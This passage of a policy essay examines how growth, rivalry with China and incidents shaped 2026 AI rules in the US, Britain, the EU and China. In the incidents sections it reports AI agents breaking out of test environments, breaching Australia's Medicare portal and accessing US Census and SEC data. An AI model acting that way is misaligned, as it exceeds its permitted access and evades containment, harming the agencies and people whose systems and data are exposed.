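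Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May at an event with technology executives, but cancelled the signing. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

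Growth, interest rates and the budget can't have changed much in those 12 days, so they don't explain the shorter review. Lobbying and rivalry with China do, but their effects are hard to separate because an executive who wanted a shorter review would naturally have mentioned China to this president.

The order is voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing system. It also covers only one danger, hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which of the most capable models count as "covered frontier models". Even so, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated it as a sharp break with the administration's earlier approach.

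SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that on 4 August officials and the leading companies discussed another voluntary check, a framework for reviewing frontier models before launch, after several incidents in which advanced models seemed to have gone rogue. The government did not publish the details, as the title of Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, indicates.

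On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January, but set no date for finishing the audits.

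| Quarter of 2026 | US growth (annual rate) | New worry about AI models | Federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2.5% | None on the scale of Mythos | Plan to override state AI laws |
| April–June | 2.2% | Mythos's hacking ability | Voluntary 30-day review |
| July–September | 4.3% | Disclosures that AI agents had hacked outside systems | Private review framework, then the accord |

Policy changed direction between the first and second quarters, when growth barely moved. The government tightened policy further in the third quarter, as growth jumped, but this is weak evidence for the theory that people want rules when they feel secure. The first estimate of third-quarter growth came out only after Trump had signed the accord. Officials knew that share prices and investment were high, but they had known that earlier in the year too.

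Rivalry with China and dependence on AI investment were also present all year, so they can't explain why policy changed, but they could explain why it stayed voluntary. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and said it would produce "unbelievable growth". This fits Lindblom's theory, because data centre investment was already driving much of the boom. Vice President JD Vance also said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

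After Anthropic refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products within six months. A government that cared only about investment would not have attacked one of the leading companies in the AI boom. The dispute was about military control and political loyalty, and it would probably have happened at any growth rate.

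The voluntary policy may also be stricter in practice than on paper. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. A company that needs federal contracts, export permissions and goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

### State laws and bills in Congress

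California has more to lose than any other state if AI companies leave. That may have weakened its AI rules, but it did not prevent them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, noting in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

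New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

States may find it easier to regulate models than data centres, because a developer that moved its offices to Texas would still want customers in New York. The laws also cost companies little. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers. These laws are weak evidence of the economy's effect on regulation, because all three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, and the laws could reflect party more than growth or unemployment.

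State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, McGuire reports, including proposals for testing models and stopping data centre construction. The White House responded in March 2026 with a national framework that focused on overriding state laws but supported some federal child safety measures. It had tried something similar through Congress in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their tax bill. The Senate, including members from states with AI companies, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Unemployment was then about 4%.

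Congress was slower to write its own rules. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributed the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation.

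One bill shows how far the debate moved in a few months. The original FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrat Lori Trahan's revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

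Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

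The new proposals came a month after an election in which AI was prominent, and after a summer of incidents, so either could have encouraged them. But they concern dangerous models. Even if voters' economic complaints helped to produce the proposals, they would do nothing for someone whose electricity bill has risen or who has lost a clerical job.

### Britain: two conclusions from weak growth

Britain's growth was still slow in 2025, and that November the government announced tax rises to repair its finances, worth about £26 billion a year by the end of the decade. It has treated AI as a way to improve both growth and its finances. In January 2025 it adopted an action plan that included "AI growth zones", where data centres would get faster planning permission and better access to power.

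The Labour Party had also promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By December 2026, after more than two years in office, it had not introduced a bill. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Companies in the United States and China do most frontier development, and he warned that Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed such a law (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His comments followed a week of warnings about AI from the intelligence service MI6 and the prime minister (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law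 is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). The government wants an international agreement first and plans to seek one during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

Reynolds's argument rests on Britain's dependence on access to AI products, whereas the United States worries about losing investment. Britain's fear of losing access is reasonable for a small market, but the main American models are still on sale in the EU, sometimes after a delay, even though the EU has imposed legal duties on model developers since August 2025. Companies would find it easier to give up Britain, which has about 69 million people, than the EU, which has about 450 million. Access could also be restricted for reasons unrelated to British law, as when the White House opposed wider access to Mythos.

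A committee of MPs with a Labour chair also wanted faster growth but reached the opposite conclusion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, argued that Britain will gain from AI only if people and firms use it widely, which they won't do if they don't trust it. The MPs thought recent incidents had damaged that trust, including AI agents breaking out of test environments and accessing government systems. They identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to examine models, make companies report incidents and stop a dangerous system.

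Weak growth is a reason to regulate AI if the committee is right about trust, but a reason to leave it alone if Reynolds is right about access, so we can't use the state of the British economy to predict which policy Britain will choose. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it wide powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a single country can't usefully regulate frontier AI. The government's most likely reason for proposing the clause is security.

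### The European Union: a delay for employers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document them. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began in August 2025. Separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026.

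Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the most prominent economic case against this timetable. In a 2024 report on competitiveness, he blamed much of Europe's productivity gap with America on its weakness in technology, and criticised the burden of its digital rules. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Two months later the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

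Besides citing competitiveness, the Commission pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The Trump administration had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules it disliked, and large European companies had asked for a delay. These pressures all favored a delay, so it isn't possible to say how much weak growth contributed.

The Commission's delay left the main duties on frontier model developers in place. It mostly helps banks, manufacturers and employers that want to use AI. Europe's economy depends more on these firms than on the leading model developers, most of which are American. Slow growth thus seems to have loosened Europe's rules on AI at work, where workers might have wanted protection, but barely changed its rules on models.

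### China: promotion with job protection

China's economy officially grew 5% in 2025, but house prices were still falling, consumers were cautious, and unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was nearly 19% in August. That month the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which presents AI as a source of new growth and aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027.

China also regulates AI more directly than the United States does. Since 2023, companies have had to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment, which covers political content as well as safety. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, the news site ifeng reported. That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already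 showed signs of escaping human control.

Courts and officials have also protected some workers. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who collected map data by hand and lost his job when his employer switched to AI. The arbitrators held that the switch was the company's own business decision and did not entitle it to end his contract. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou ruled similarly for a quality-control worker who had refused a 40% pay cut after AI took over part of his work. Such rulings make employers pay for the adjustment, which suits local governments that are short of money.

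China's job-protection measures fit economic conditions better than anything else the four governments did. Youth unemployment was high, and the ruling party worries about unrest. China's safety statements fit less well, because neither growth nor the budget explains a warning about loss of control. Rivalry with the United States might have produced the opposite policy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as drifting apart on AI governance, although they agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. It is hard to judge how much public opinion influenced any of these decisions, because China has no competitive elections and a controlled press.

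### What members of 33 parliaments propose

Speeches show what politicians want even where no law exists yet. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms in each language, then used an AI model to pick out the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and to label what each speaker proposed. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model agreed with a human coder about relevance 97.8% of the time. It was somewhat less reliable at labelling the proposals.

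| Proposal | Share of all proposals | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up adoption | 55.2% | Public investment, infrastructure, help for firms |
| Regulate or restrict | 21.8% | Safeguards, rights for workers, moratoriums, robot taxes |
| Train people | 20.6% | Retraining, AI lessons in schools |
| Compensate losers | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

Compensation, which was central to the bargain Ruggie described for trade, is almost absent. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that AI may not yet have created enough identifiable losers for parties to organise around. Parliaments may turn to compensation once more people lose their jobs, though the history of Trade Adjustment Assistance suggests help could arrive late.

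AI and work is still a small subject in speeches. AI came up in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two shares gives about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 and 0.6% in early 2026.

Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat to work, while at least 80% of those from conservative and liberal parties presented it as an opportunity. The radical right sided with the conservatives. Anelli and colleagues found that workers exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right, but radical-right politicians mostly ask for faster AI adoption.

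Chueri and Törnberg found that members of governing parties were more likely than members of the opposition to call AI an opportunity and propose investment in it, even among parties of the same type in the same country. This fits the idea that politicians favor AI more when holding office makes them responsible for growth. But the comparison can't rule out that parties that already liked AI were more likely to win office.

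The study doesn't test whether proposals vary with the economy. Its main model predicts how often a party makes proposals from the type of party, the country and the year, and doesn't include growth, unemployment or interest rates. The raw differences between countries show little sign of a link with growth. The Spanish and Italian parliaments were among those that talked most about threats, although Spain's economy grew by nearly 3% in 2025 and Italy's by less than 1%. The German and Taiwanese parliaments both talked mainly about opportunity, although Germany's economy barely grew and Taiwan's grew by more than 7%. Unemployment might explain the differences better, since Spain's is among the highest in Europe, but one country isn't enough to show that.

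Researchers could add each country's unemployment rate to the model. But 33 parliaments over four years would give them at most 132 combinations of country and year, and unemployment changed little in many of them, so they could probably detect only a strong effect. Speeches are also easier to make than laws, and a minister who praises retraining may never fund it.

### Rules that follow incidents

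In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning tougher rules for AI, according to the technology magazine Information Age. The plans followed news of the breach, with no comparable change in the economy at the time.

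American agencies had a similar experience. In September Nextgov, a news site that covers the federal government, reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. Although the same company caused the problems in both countries in the same year, Washington responded mainly with an accord under which companies check themselves, while Australia was considering new restrictions.

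A plausible reason for the difference is that the United States depends more on the AI industry. The companies and much of their investment are there, so strict rules would threaten American growth more than Australian growth. But Trump was also more hostile to regulation in general than Australia's Labor government, and Australia had not yet turned its plans into law, so this comparison does not establish that dependence was the cause.

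In Coffee's account of financial regulation, a disaster leads to strict laws, which then erode as public attention fades. The AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller than a banking crisis, and in the United States they have mostly led to voluntary promises, which companies could abandon without any change in the law. McGuire warns that waiting to legislate makes a badly designed law more likely, because Congress might write one in a hurry after a crisis.

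Incidents explain the timing of most new checks on frontier models better than growth, interest rates or budgets do. Their effect on public opinion is harder to measure. Rugaber and colleagues report that the White House meeting, held five weeks before an election, aimed to address Americans' fears about AI. Officials may have been responding to the incidents, to voters who had heard about them, or to both.

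### Models, workplaces and data centres

The measures fall into a pattern when we sort them by what they regulate.

| Government | Models | Use at work | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary reviews and audits; bills to block dangerous models | Little beyond existing labour law | Tax relief for equipment; company promises on schools and energy costs |
| US states and towns | Safety frameworks, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits | Some limits on AI in hiring | Local bans and proposed moratoriums |
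| United Kingdom | No AI law; proposed inspection powers | No new law | Growth zones with faster permits |
| European Union | Duties in force since 2025 | Duties on hiring software postponed to December 2027 | Plan to at least triple capacity |
| China | Registration and assessment; new legislation planned | Rulings against dismissals because of AI | State-directed construction |

Economic complaints have had the most effect on data centres, as the local ballot measures and the governors' races showed. Trump responded to this discontent before the election, saying at the September meeting that companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. He predicted that data centres would become "very popular", but said they might have to go overseas if opposition continued. The companies also offered the government audits of their models.

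Few measures protect jobs. China's rulings are the main exception. The EU delayed its rules on hiring software just as concern about AI and work was growing. Governments may do more to protect jobs if layoffs become easier to blame on AI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop new data centre construction until strong AI rules are in place. A few months earlier, Sanders had warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. The bill's sponsors would use control over construction, where opposition is strongest, to get wider rules on AI.

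Data centre limits can slow model development even without rules on models, because training requires computing power. If one state stops new construction for a year, companies can build elsewhere, but widespread limits would delay training and make it more expensive. They would affect safe and dangerous models alike, and a developer could respond by shifting computing power from serving customers to training.

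Copyright is the main economic grievance that directly affects model development. Writers and artists object to companies training models on their work without paying, and their demands affect what data a developer can use. In the 33 parliaments, 36% of the proposals for regulation concerned copyright, the media and creative work, compared with 27% for protecting jobs from displacement. These made up about 8% of all proposals, more than three times the share for compensation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. They sued under an old law in a year of low unemployment, and would have had the same claim in a recession.
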